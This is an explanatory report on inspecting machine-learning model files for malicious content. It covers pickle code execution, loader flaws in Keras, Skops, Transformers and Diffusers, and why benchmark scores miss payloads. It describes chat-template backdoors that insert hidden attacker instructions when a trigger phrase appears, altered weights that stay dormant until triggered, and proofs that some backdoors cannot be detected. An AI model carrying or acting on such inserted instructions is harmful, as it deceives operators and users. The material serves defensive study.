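# Inspecting machine-learning model files for malicious content: why benchmarks miss it and what inspection requires

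## What a model file contains and how teams check one

Model file inspection means checking a stored machine-learning model for content that could harm the people who open it or rely on its answers. People share a trained model as a file or a folder of files, called a model artefact. Training from scratch takes a great deal of computing, so engineers and companies often reuse someone else's model (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). They usually get it from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models. Before adopting a download, a team commonly runs a benchmark evaluation, which scores the model's outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. But an artefact can also contain commands for the user's computer or hidden instructions for the model, and finding those requires inspecting the file itself.

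### The parts of an artefact

Weights make up nearly all of an artefact's size. They are the numbers a model acquires in training, arranged in large arrays called tensors. Weights do nothing without an architecture, the layers and mathematical operations that use them. In Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, the architecture comes from a configuration and modelling code, according to the company's guide *Loading models*. The configuration lists values such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and the modelling code builds the layers from those values.

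The Transformers library includes the modelling code for established architectures. A model with an unusual design can bring its own Python files, which Transformers runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. The option is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises enabling it only for repositories that the user trusts and whose code the user has read. Because a repository can change later, the loading guide also recommends pinning the download to a specific revision.

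Language models also need a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that a language model needs this template because it takes in one sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template adds marks that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. Most templates use Jinja2, a general templating language with conditions, loops and string handling, and the software runs the template at every call. Developers use this flexibility for features such as tool calling, but it also allows a template to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. In Transformers,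 the template is stored in the tokenizer's configuration file, and another page of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows developers how to upload the tokenizer and template together.

A model may be stored in one file or several. Transformers splits any set of weights above 50 GB into several files and adds an index that maps each parameter to the file holding it. GGUF, a format for running language models locally, packs the weights, settings, tokenizer data and chat template into a single binary file. According to the GGML project's specification, this file is meant to contain all the information needed to load the model. This is convenient, but a user who thinks of the file as "the weights" may not know that it also contains a program, the chat template.

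### Between the developer and the user

People often run a model file made by someone other than the organisation that trained the model. Large developers typically release weights at full numerical precision, and these weights need more memory than most personal computers have. Volunteers and small organisations then quantise the weights (round them to a coarser scale) and convert them to formats such as GGUF. Fogel and colleagues call this an implicit chain of trust between the original provider and whoever redistributes the model.

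A substantial share of downloads passes through that chain. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs, counting at most one download per user per day. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any original developer.

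Several publishers often repackage the same model. In *EvoCache*, Wang and Buyya (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face on 22 August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models in that set, 61 came from at least two independent publishers, and those 61 had a median of three publishers. They then grouped versions of the same model, at the same quantisation setting, from different publishers. In 724 of 738 groups (98.1%), the publishers had no identical file in common. The files differ for ordinary reasons. Publishers calibrate the rounding on different sample texts, choose different number types for some tensors, or write the descriptive fields in another order.

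Wang and Buyya wanted to speed up downloads in web browsers, but their result also matters for security. A difference between two publishers' copies of a model is almost no evidence of tampering, because untampered copies nearly always differ. In 23 pairs of files whose publishers had calibrated differently, the names and shapes of the tensors always matched, and at the median 81% of the comparable bytes were equal. Comparing files at this level would expose a missing or additional tensor, but probably not a small deliberate change to the weights, because a very large number of weights differ for harmless reasons. Signatures could in principle tie a copy to its maker, but few users of repackaged models can count on finding one that covers the whole file.

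### Code or data, whole models or weights

Serialisation means writing a model from a computer's memory to a file. Loading, or deserialisation, means rebuilding the model from that file. Kellas and colleagues describe a saver program and a loader program, which different people usually write with the same machine-learning library. The loader in Transformers, for example, creates a model with random weights, then replaces them with the trained weights from the file. Both programs must use the same format, and that format limits what a file can make the loader do.

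*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies the model formats of five popular frameworks in two ways. The first is whether a format is code-based or data-based. Code-based formats serialise program objects directly. The main example is pickle, Python's general serialisation format, whose files are short programs that can call Python functions when someone loads them. Data-based formats describe the model's structure in a notation such as JSON, and the loader builds the model from that description. The second is whether a file is self-contained, so that one command restores the complete model, or holds only the weights or only the configuration, so that the user must get the rest elsewhere.

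The table applies both distinctions to the main formats. Digregorio and colleagues did not classify Safetensors or GGUF, so those rows follow the descriptions by Kellas and colleagues and by Fogel and colleagues.

| Format | Main use | Code or data | What the file restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | PyTorch, scikit-learn | Code | Whole model, or weights only in PyTorch's restricted mode |
| Keras archive (.keras) | Keras | Data, with Python code in some custom layers | Whole model |
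| HDF5 (.h5) | Older Keras models | Data, with Python code in some whole-model files | Whole model or weights only |
| SavedModel | TensorFlow | Data describing a graph of operations | Whole model |
| ONNX | Moving models between frameworks | Data describing a graph of permitted operations | Whole model, mainly for producing outputs |
| Safetensors (2022) | Sharing weights | Data | Weights only |
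| GGUF (2023) | Running language models locally | Data, with a chat template | Everything a compatible program needs |

A file marked "data" in the third column can still be unsafe. TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted SavedModel files, and a loader that follows a JSON description can still run an attacker's command, as the next section explains. Someone also has to supply the architecture for a weights-only file, and Digregorio and colleagues observe that the original risk returns if that code comes from an unverified source. A Safetensors file may hold only numbers and a header, but the same folder may contain a Python script and a chat template, so a team that has confirmed the format of the weights has checked only one part of the download.

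### Three phases of use

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of a model into loading, inference and training. During inference, the model turns inputs into outputs without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, for example when a company adapts a downloaded model to its own documents.

A model file can cause harm during loading, inference or training. Loading is the best-known danger, because a file that can call functions may call a harmful one before the model has produced any output. Inference is also open to attack, since the chat template runs at each call, and researchers have built models that misuse legitimate TensorFlow functions to reach files and the network. During both inference and training, the framework acts on objects from the file, whose contents an attacker may have chosen.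 The effects on the computer are similar in every phase and include reading or changing files, opening network connections and starting new processes. A check that ends once the model has loaded therefore does not cover inference or training.

### Three kinds of malicious content

Malicious code acts on the user's computer. Its payload, the part that does the harm, might be a command that copies stored passwords or gives a stranger remote control of the machine. The model's answers can stay good because the attack does not depend on them.

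Inserted instructions act on the model through the text it reads. Fogel and colleagues write an artefact as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the chat template, which turns a conversation m into the text T(m) that the model reads. An attacker replaces T with a modified template T′ that normally produces the same text, T′(m) = T(m). When the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, T′ puts the attacker's instructions before T(m), ahead of anything the system's operator has written. Such a phrase is a trigger, an input that makes a tampered model or template behave differently from the original. The weights θ do not change, and the user never sees the added text.

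An attacker can also alter the model itself by replacing its weights θ with θ′, with or without changing T. The attacker can do this by planting examples in the training data, training the finished model a little further, or editing the parameters directly. The malicious behavior can again stay dormant until a trigger appears, but this change adds no line to the file that a reader could find, because it only alters numbers.

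The kinds are defined by what the content does, and one part of an artefact can carry more than one kind. In 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, let a malicious template execute commands on the computer because the program ran templates without isolating them. Isolation removes that danger but has no effect on inserted instructions, which use only features that every template engine has to support. Researchers have also hidden malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where it hardly affects the model and does nothing until another program extracts it.

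### How a benchmark evaluation proceeds

LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool with more than 60 benchmarks, lets a team run the usual check with one command. The example in its documentation tests GPT-2, a model on Hugging Face, on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The tool fetches the model file, loads it, runs the model on the test items, and scores the responses. The team then compares the result with the developer's published figure or the scores of rival models.

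The model loads before the first test item, so any code that runs on loading has already run on the evaluator's machine before there is a score. The command's settings also determine which parts of the artefact the evaluation uses. LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates* describes an option that turns on the model's own template, and LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference* lists another that allows Python code from the hub to run. If the template option is off, an evaluation can produce a valid score for the weights without using the template that users will later depend on. The tool can also test a model through an online interface, in which case the evaluator may never have the file.

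The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a joint document of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to start with the purpose of the test and then define precisely what they want to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then choose benchmarks, set the prompts and scoring rules, run the test and look for faults in it. This procedure measures how well a model does a given kind of task under stated conditions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards agency, acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

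The international document comes closest to checking the model file when it recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's reported scores and investigate large gaps, because heavy quantisation or a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model unnoticed. This comparison will catch accidents and clumsy tampering that lower the score. None of the steps involves examining the file, which is reasonable because the document covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. Advice to individual users has a similar emphasis. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) advises people choosing a model not to rely on download counts alone, to read the documentation and to look at performance on relevant benchmarks. These steps help them find a model that works well.

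### What the attacker can and cannot do

In most of this research, the attacker has limited powers. In the threat model of Digregorio and colleagues (2025), the attacker can create, modify and distribute artefacts, but has no prior access to the victim's computer and no control over its software, its configuration or the options the victim chooses when loading the file. The attacker either publishes the file on a hub, disguised as a legitimate model, or sends it directly by email or through shared storage.

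Inserting instructions takes even less work. The attacker that Fogel and colleagues describe downloads a GGUF file, replaces its template using standard open-source tools and publishes the copy, without training anything or changing the weights. They consider tampering through training more resource-intensive. Either kind of attacker looks much like the volunteers who convert models for others, since they all publish modified copies of someone else's work. The victim is a developer who assumes that the template is harmless formatting and that a high download count is a sign of safety. Whatever is in the file carries over into every application the developer builds on it and reaches the people who use those applications, most of whom will never know which file it was.

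## How loading a model file can run code

A loader processes a model file according to the rules of its format. Some formats require little more than copying numbers into memory. Others let the file specify which functions the loader calls, so whoever wrote the file can run code on the computer that opens it. Most of the evidence for this comes from researchers who study a format and its loader's source code, then build a file to confirm what they found. One working file proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show how often attackers use it.

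### The pickle machine

Pickle is the clearest case because its files are programs. Python includes a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which executes a file's instructions in order. The machine works mainly with a stack, a pile of objects where instructions add or remove items at the top. It also has a numbered store for objects that the program will reuse. The STOP instruction makes the machine return the object on top of the stack, which in a model file is the model or its weights.

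Most instructions do routine work, such as pushing a number or starting an empty list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ones that matter for security into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class from a Python module and push it onto the stack. Invocation instructions take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and push the result. Alteration instructions change an existing object, for example by adding an item to a list.

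Harmless files also need instructions that call functions. As Kellas and colleagues explain, a Python class can have a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments. When Python saves an object of that class, it calls the method and writes the function's name and the arguments into the file as instructions. On loading, the pickle machine calls the function to rebuild the object. In their example, a library's tensor class registers a function that reads weights from disk and returns a tensor.

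The pickle format does not restrict which functions a file can name. An attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands, and the machine will call it when it loads the file. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, yet pickle remains in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them.

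### A harmless example

The program below is a complete pickle file of 29 bytes. It calls Python's `len` function to count the letters in "model" and puts the result in a list. The last column shows the stack after each step, with the top on the right.

| Step | Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `EMPTY_LIST` | Pushes a new, empty list | `[]` |
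| 2 | `GLOBAL builtins len` | Imports `len` and pushes it | `[]`, `len` |
| 3 | `BINUNICODE "model"` | Pushes the text | `[]`, `len`, `"model"` |
| 4 | `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `[]`, `len`, `("model",)` |
| 5 | `REDUCE` | Calls `len("model")` and pushes the result | `[]`, `5` |
| 6 | `APPEND` | Moves the result into the list below it | `[5]` |
| 7 | `STOP` | Returns the list to the user's program | empty |

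Step 2 is an import, step 5 is an invocation and step 6 is an alteration. The user's program receives the list `[5]`, with no sign that a function ran. The call happened at step 5, before the loader returned anything, so checking the returned object's type is too late to prevent it. A malicious file can make a harmful call and then rebuild a model that works normally, so successful loading doesn't show that the file is safe.

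### What a list of instructions reveals

A pickle program has no loops, jumps or conditions. The machine executes each instruction once, in order, from the first to STOP, so a tool can list every instruction the program will execute without running any of them. Python's own `pickletools` module prints such a listing. Unlike an ordinary Python script, a pickle program cannot have a branch of its own that runs only on a certain date.

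A pickle's power comes from the ordinary Python functions it calls. These can loop, branch and open network connections, and some accept an entire program as an argument. The list of pickle instructions shows where the pickle calls a function, but what happens next depends on that function.

The function's name does not always show whether a file is harmful. Qin and colleagues point out that some harmless YOLO models, which detect objects in images, import `getattr`, a function that looks up part of a Python object by name. The models use it to rebuild a component of the detector, but an attacker could use it to reach more dangerous functions. The name may also be missing, because Pickle's extension instructions contain only a number, which Python looks up in a registry to find the function. An earlier instruction in the same file can change that registry. An inspector therefore has to follow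 how each instruction affects later ones, as in the table above, and not just search the listing for suspicious names.

Frameworks often pack pickle programs inside ZIP or other archives. According to Qin and colleagues, a framework loading a model first locates these embedded programs and then executes them. An inspection tool has to find the same programs. If it searches the archive differently, it may miss one that the framework will run.

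### Safetensors: a length, a header and numbers

A Safetensors file has no instructions. Suppose a file holds one tensor, named `w`, with two 32-bit numbers. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which is 56 here. The next 56 bytes are the header, written in JSON and padded with two spaces:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

The header gives the type of the numbers, the shape of the tensor and the range of bytes the tensor's data occupies, counted from the end of the header. The last eight of the file's 72 bytes are the two numbers. A real model file has the same layout, with thousands of entries in the header and gigabytes of numbers after it.

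To load this file, a program reads the length, parses the header, checks that the byte ranges make sense and copies the numbers into memory. No step uses a function name from the file. The format also requires the ranges to cover everything after the header without gaps, so every byte there must belong to a tensor. The header may include a metadata entry with free text, such as the name of the framework that saved the file, which the loader treats as text.

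Kellas and colleagues link the format's good reputation to this narrow range of operations, and note that it has also passed independent security audits.

### GGUF: a template before the weights and room after them

GGUF is also a data format, but it stores much more than tensors. Its parts follow one another in a fixed order.

| Part of the file | Content |
|---|---|
| First 24 bytes | The letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
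| Metadata | Named settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually the chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
| Weights | The numbers themselves, with padding so that each tensor starts at a regular interval |
| Anything further | Undefined by the format |

The chat template is an ordinary text entry in a GGUF file's metadata. The loader copies it into memory like any other setting, and the software runs it only when a conversation begins. A check for code that executes on loading would therefore miss hidden instructions in the template. However, the template is easy to read because the metadata comes before the weights, so an inspector can extract it without processing the many gigabytes that follow.

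The end of the file needs a separate check. GGUF has no field for the total length of the file, and a program that runs the model reads each tensor at the position listed in the tensor table, so it ignores any bytes after the last tensor. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an attacker stored a Windows program there. Loading the model does not start such a program, because other code has to extract it first. An inspector can calculate where the last tensor ends from its position, shape and number type, and compare the result with the size of the file. There is no ordinary reason for the file to extend several megabytes past that point.

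### JSON that a loader turns back into code

Safetensors loads safely because its loader does very little, but other formats described as data may have loaders that do a great deal. To test this, Digregorio and colleagues compared five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub), chosen for their popularity in a 2022 survey of practitioners.

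Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. Kaggle relied on isolating its online notebooks, which doesn't protect someone who downloads the file. PyTorch Hub stores no models itself. Its loading function fetches a GitHub repository and runs a Python script from it.

Among the frameworks, two mechanisms promised security while restoring a complete model from one file: safe mode in Keras, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON. Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a file run an attacker's code during loading. Before this work, the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) had no entry for the current Keras format and only one for Skops, probably because few people had looked for flaws.

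A Keras archive contains a configuration that names a Python module and class for each layer of the model. The loader imports each class and creates an object from it. In pickle machine terms, this is an import followed by an invocation. Keras also has Lambda layers, which wrap Python code from the model's author, and the saved file can include that code. Safe mode, which is on by default, blocks this code.

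In the first flaw (CVE-2025-1550), the loader did not properly check that the item named in the configuration was a layer, so a file could name a function that starts another program, without using any Lambda code. Keras 3.9 limited imports to an allowlist of modules, most of them Keras's own. The researchers then showed that Keras's own code was enough for an attack. Their second file used a Lambda layer to call an internal Keras function that turns safe mode off, and then loaded harmful content (CVE-2025-9906). A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported a related flaw that let a file make Keras download other files (CVE-2025-8747). The Keras developers responded by accepting only types of object that Keras is designed to save, and by blocking several internal functions.

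The third Keras flaw (CVE-2025-9905) was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without a warning, when loading files in the older HDF5 format. Since version 3.11.3, safe mode also covers these files.

Skops instead lists any untrusted types in a file and loads the file only after the user has approved them. Two of its flaws came from a mismatch between the name Skops presented for approval and the one it used. A user could approve what looked like an ordinary integer type while the file reached functions that run arbitrary code (CVE-2025-54413 and CVE-2025-54412). Hugging Face's scanners marked the researchers' test files for both flaws as safe. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both. The remaining flaw was in a function that generates a model's documentation page. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, this function silently switched to a pickle-based loader, whatever the file's extension (CVE-2025-54886).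 Version 0.13.0 does so only if the user explicitly allows pickle.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that formats that can express more are more dangerous. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees into one prediction, supports their conclusion. Its standard format is also JSON, but every XGBoost model has the same basic structure, and the library supplies all the code, so the file only has to provide values. Keras files have to describe many kinds of layers, including ones the model's author invented, so the loader needs a way to turn names into code.

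Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, went further and told the researchers that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." It declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability and no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. It added that the Keras team might disagree, and the Keras team did fix the problem. The remark is hard to dispute for formats that restore whole Python models, given the six flaws in two libraries that had advertised their security. But it is too broad to cover every model file, since a Safetensors file doesn't specify any function for the loader to call.

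The fixes protect only people who install them. After the release of Keras 3.9, Digregorio and colleagues found that versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. They present this as a hint of slow adoption, not proof, but it suggests that a team should check its loader's version as well as the file.

### Python code beside the weights

Python files that accompany a model can also run code on the user's machine. In Transformers, an entry in the configuration file links the model's classes to these files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes that if a user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the files run before the library reads any weights. The format of the weights therefore doesn't affect whether this code runs.

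With the setting off, the library is not supposed to run a repository's code. This works only if the library checks the setting everywhere it could run that code. In 2026 researchers found several places where the check was missing, both in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images and other media.

#### Transformers

The most serious of the Transformers flaws, described in *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), let a single entry in a malicious configuration file download and run Python code from an attacker's repository. The user only had to load the model in the standard way, and the library never checked `trust_remote_code`.

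*One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, by Pluto Security, the company that discovered the flaw, traces it to three design decisions. Transformers copied every entry in the configuration file onto an internal object, including entries that only the library was meant to set. One of these internal entries selects the code for attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to each other. The library let this entry name a repository on the hub, and it imported whatever Python package it found there. Each decision had a plausible purpose, such as letting users download faster attention code. The developers had anticipated part of the problem. They removed the internal entry when saving a configuration and replaced its public counterpart when reading one, but they did not filter out the internal entry when reading.

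The two sources disagree about who was exposed. NVD lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security lists only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also had the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable code. Since `kernels` had to be installed too, the company's count of about 232 million downloads of affected versions in 27 weeks overstates the exposure. `kernels` was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in that period. Almost three months after the fix, affected versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

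In another case, a downloaded configuration could override a user's explicit refusal to run remote code. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Its loader took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the repository's own configuration and applied it to a second model nested inside the first. NVD includes "model evaluation workers", the kind of system a team uses to benchmark a downloaded model, among the systems at high risk. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, gives 5.2.0 as the last affected version, while GitLab lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected. Until someone resolves the difference, 5.5.0 is the safer minimum.

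A milder flaw involves writing code to disk without running it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, concerns scripts that customise how a model generates text. Transformers saved such a script in its cache before asking whether the user trusted it. If the user declined, the library did not run the script but left it on the disk, where a later load that the user trusted might use it. No patch existed when the notice was published on 1 September 2026. CERT/CC advised users to avoid the affected function with untrusted repositories and to inspect or clear the cache periodically. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), last changed in late October, gives a later range of affected versions.

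Accessory files can also be dangerous. GCVE's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* describes a flaw in how Transformers loaded checkpoints, the files used to resume an interrupted training run. The library relied on a PyTorch safeguard that has no effect in versions below 2.6. With those versions, a malicious file in the checkpoint could run code, even if the file was meant only to restore the random-number generator's state. Corgea's *transformers*, a security company's list of advisories, includes another flaw, from 2026 (CVE-2026-9856), in which chat template names could cause the library to write files to arbitrary locations when a user saved a model.

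#### Diffusers

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, three flaws in Diffusers all arose because the library checked for untrusted code at one point and loaded the code at another.

OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes the simplest version of this error. The check was part of the function that downloads a model. Loading a model from a local folder skipped that function, so the library ran any custom code in the folder unchecked. In another variant, the user loaded a model from one repository and custom code from a second. The library looked for code in the first repository, then ran the code from the second.

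GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) describes a flaw in Diffusers that let a repository run its own code without the user setting any special options. Diffusers constructed a file name incorrectly, so it would run a Python file included in the repository while the repository's configuration appeared to request a standard component. GitHub marked this record as withdrawn, but the flaw has its own CVE number, and its discoverer argued that it was a separate defect.

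The last of the three depended on timing. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), Diffusers downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a second request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could deliver unchecked code. The gap lasted about half a second in the discoverer's test, so an attacker could hardly target a specific user, but repeated changes to a popular model might reach a small share of the people downloading it. Pinning the download to a specific commit, a saved state of the repository, prevents this attack because both requests then return the same version.

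Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three by moving the check into the function that loads every such Python file. Developers no longer have to remember to add the check each time they write new code that calls this function.

The table gives the versions for the flaws in both libraries.

| Library and flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, checkpoint loading (CVE-2026-1839) | Before 5.0.0rc3, with PyTorch below 2.6 (GCVE) | 5.0.0rc3 |
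| Transformers, attention setting (CVE-2026-4372) | Before 5.3.0 (NVD), or 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with `kernels` (Pluto Security) | 5.3.0 |
| Transformers, LightGlue (CVE-2026-5241) | Up to 5.2.0 (OSV), or before 5.5.0 (GitLab) | 5.5.0 according to GitLab |
| Transformers, script written to disk (CVE-2026-80047) | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 (CERT/CC), later revised to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 (OSV) | No patch on 1 September 2026 |
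| Diffusers, misplaced check (CVE-2026-44513) | Before 0.38.0 (OSV) | 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, file name error (CVE-2026-44827) | Before 0.38.0 (GCVE) | 0.38.0 |
| Diffusers, change between requests (PYSEC-2026-2446) | Before 0.38.0 (OSV) | 0.38.0 |

The configuration file matters to an inspector because it can determine which code the library fetches. In the LightGlue case, it could even change the user's security setting. A scan of only the weights could have missed an attack through any flaw in this table, since an attacker can exploit even the checkpoint flaw through a file that holds no weights.

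### Graphs that act during inference

TensorFlow's SavedModel format and ONNX store a model as a graph, a network of operations that process the input. Loading the file reconstructs the graph, but the operations generally run later, when the model receives an input, so a harmful one may do nothing while the file loads.

The harm a graph can do depends on the operations available to it. TensorFlow includes operations for reading and writing files, which legitimate programs need for tasks such as loading training data. An attacker can place the same operations in a model. Digregorio and colleagues therefore classify SavedModel as a format that permits arbitrary code execution by design. ONNX has a limited set of predefined operators, most of them mathematical, although external libraries can add more. The scikit-learn documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving a model. However,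 many types of scikit-learn model cannot be converted to ONNX, and a converted model is poorly suited to further training.

Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both formats permit operations an attacker could abuse in particular settings, but that nobody had observed a real attack of this kind. An inspector can list the operations in a graph without running it and look for any that access files or the network, or that come from an external library.

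## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish

A benchmark estimates how well a model answers a certain kind of question. The evaluator marks each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and wants to know the average mark over all questions of that kind. The benchmark score is the average over only the questions in the test, so it differs from the true average by some sampling error. For a model that answers 80% of such questions correctly, a test of 14,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.34 percentage points.

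A benchmark score is a good measurement of f, the function the model computes. The safety of a model file also depends on what the file does to the computer and on what f does with inputs outside the test.

### Payloads that run on loading

A payload that runs when a model file loads is not part of the function the model computes. Suppose an attacker modifies a good model's file to include a command that copies the user's passwords. The clean and malicious files hold the same weights and build the same network, so they compute the same function. With the same test settings, they get the same score on every item of any benchmark, however long or hard it is.

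Bayes' theorem gives the consequence for someone who has just seen a good score:

odds of malice after the score = odds before × P(score | malicious) ÷ P(score | harmless)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one downloaded file in 1,000 is malicious. If malicious files are as likely as harmless ones to reach the score, the ratio is 1, and a file that reaches it still has a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious.

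The ratio can differ from 1 if attackers' models are better or worse than other people's. Some attackers may not bother to include a working model. If half of all malicious files contained a useless one, a good score would halve the odds that a file is malicious, to about one in 2,000. If attackers preferred to copy the best models, a good score would slightly raise those odds. Attackers control the ratio, and they can get a high score just by downloading a strong model and republishing it.

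Running the benchmark triggers the payload before the first test item, and the payload could falsify the result. The payload typically runs in the same program as the evaluation, where it may be able to reach the test questions, the scoring code and the results file. The score would therefore not be reliable evidence of the model's quality either. Scoring the saved outputs on a separate machine would protect the scoring code, but the payload could still have changed the outputs.

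### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

Inserted instructions and altered weights do change the model's answers, but sometimes only on inputs that contain a trigger. If a share p of all inputs contains the trigger, and the test items are independent random draws from those inputs, the chance that at least one of n items contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is 14,000, roughly the size of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the chance is about 1.4%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls for rarer triggers in a test of the same size.

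| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 14,000 random items include it | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.4% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0014% | About 3 billion |

A benchmark can also include the trigger without anyone noticing. If one triggered item turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the score falls by 1/14,000, or 0.007 percentage points, and the standard error is nearly fifty times larger. Only someone who read the individual answers could spot the strange one. Even if a perfect reader checked all 14,000 answers and found nothing odd, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that such a trigger exists would fall by only 1.4% in relative terms.

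These figures overstate the benchmark's chance of detecting the trigger, because they treat the test items as random draws. Many benchmarks are public, so an attacker can search their questions and choose a phrase that none of them contains. The chance of detection is then zero, however many public items the evaluator runs. In actual use, the same phrase might appear in every letter that one company's customers write, or the attacker might type it in. Researchers have built tampered models of this kind and found that their scores change little, as the next section describes.

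### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases an evaluator cannot find one, either by choosing test inputs more cleverly or by studying the weights. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its bits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this service to applicants.

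The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares an honest training procedure with a malicious one that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given classifier with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number that sets the strength of the cryptography. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter.

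How much an observer can see matters a great deal, and the paper defines three levels:

- With statistic access, the observer sees only averages, such as the expected loss. A reader of benchmark scores is in this position.
- With black-box access, the observer can submit any input and see the output.
- With white-box access, the observer has the full description of the model, including every weight.

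#### Black-box access

The black-box result applies to every kind of model. The attacker adds a check to the original classifier using a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key verifies them. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model outputs the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's answer.

Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. Ordinary accuracy is therefore unchanged. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A simpler version in the same paper replaces the signature with a checksum. If the checksum is 40 bits long, a given input has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering the backdoor, but the attacker can make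 any input trigger it by changing at most 41 of its values.

Someone who opens the file has a better chance of finding a backdoor than someone who only queries the model. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the signature check is part of the network and that a reader may recognise it, although that reader still cannot produce a working trigger.

#### White-box access

The stronger result withstands a reader who has all the weights, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random numbers from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which training never changes. Each unit computes a feature of the input x,

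cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where g is a random vector, b is a random shift, and ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Training only sets how much each feature counts towards the final answer.

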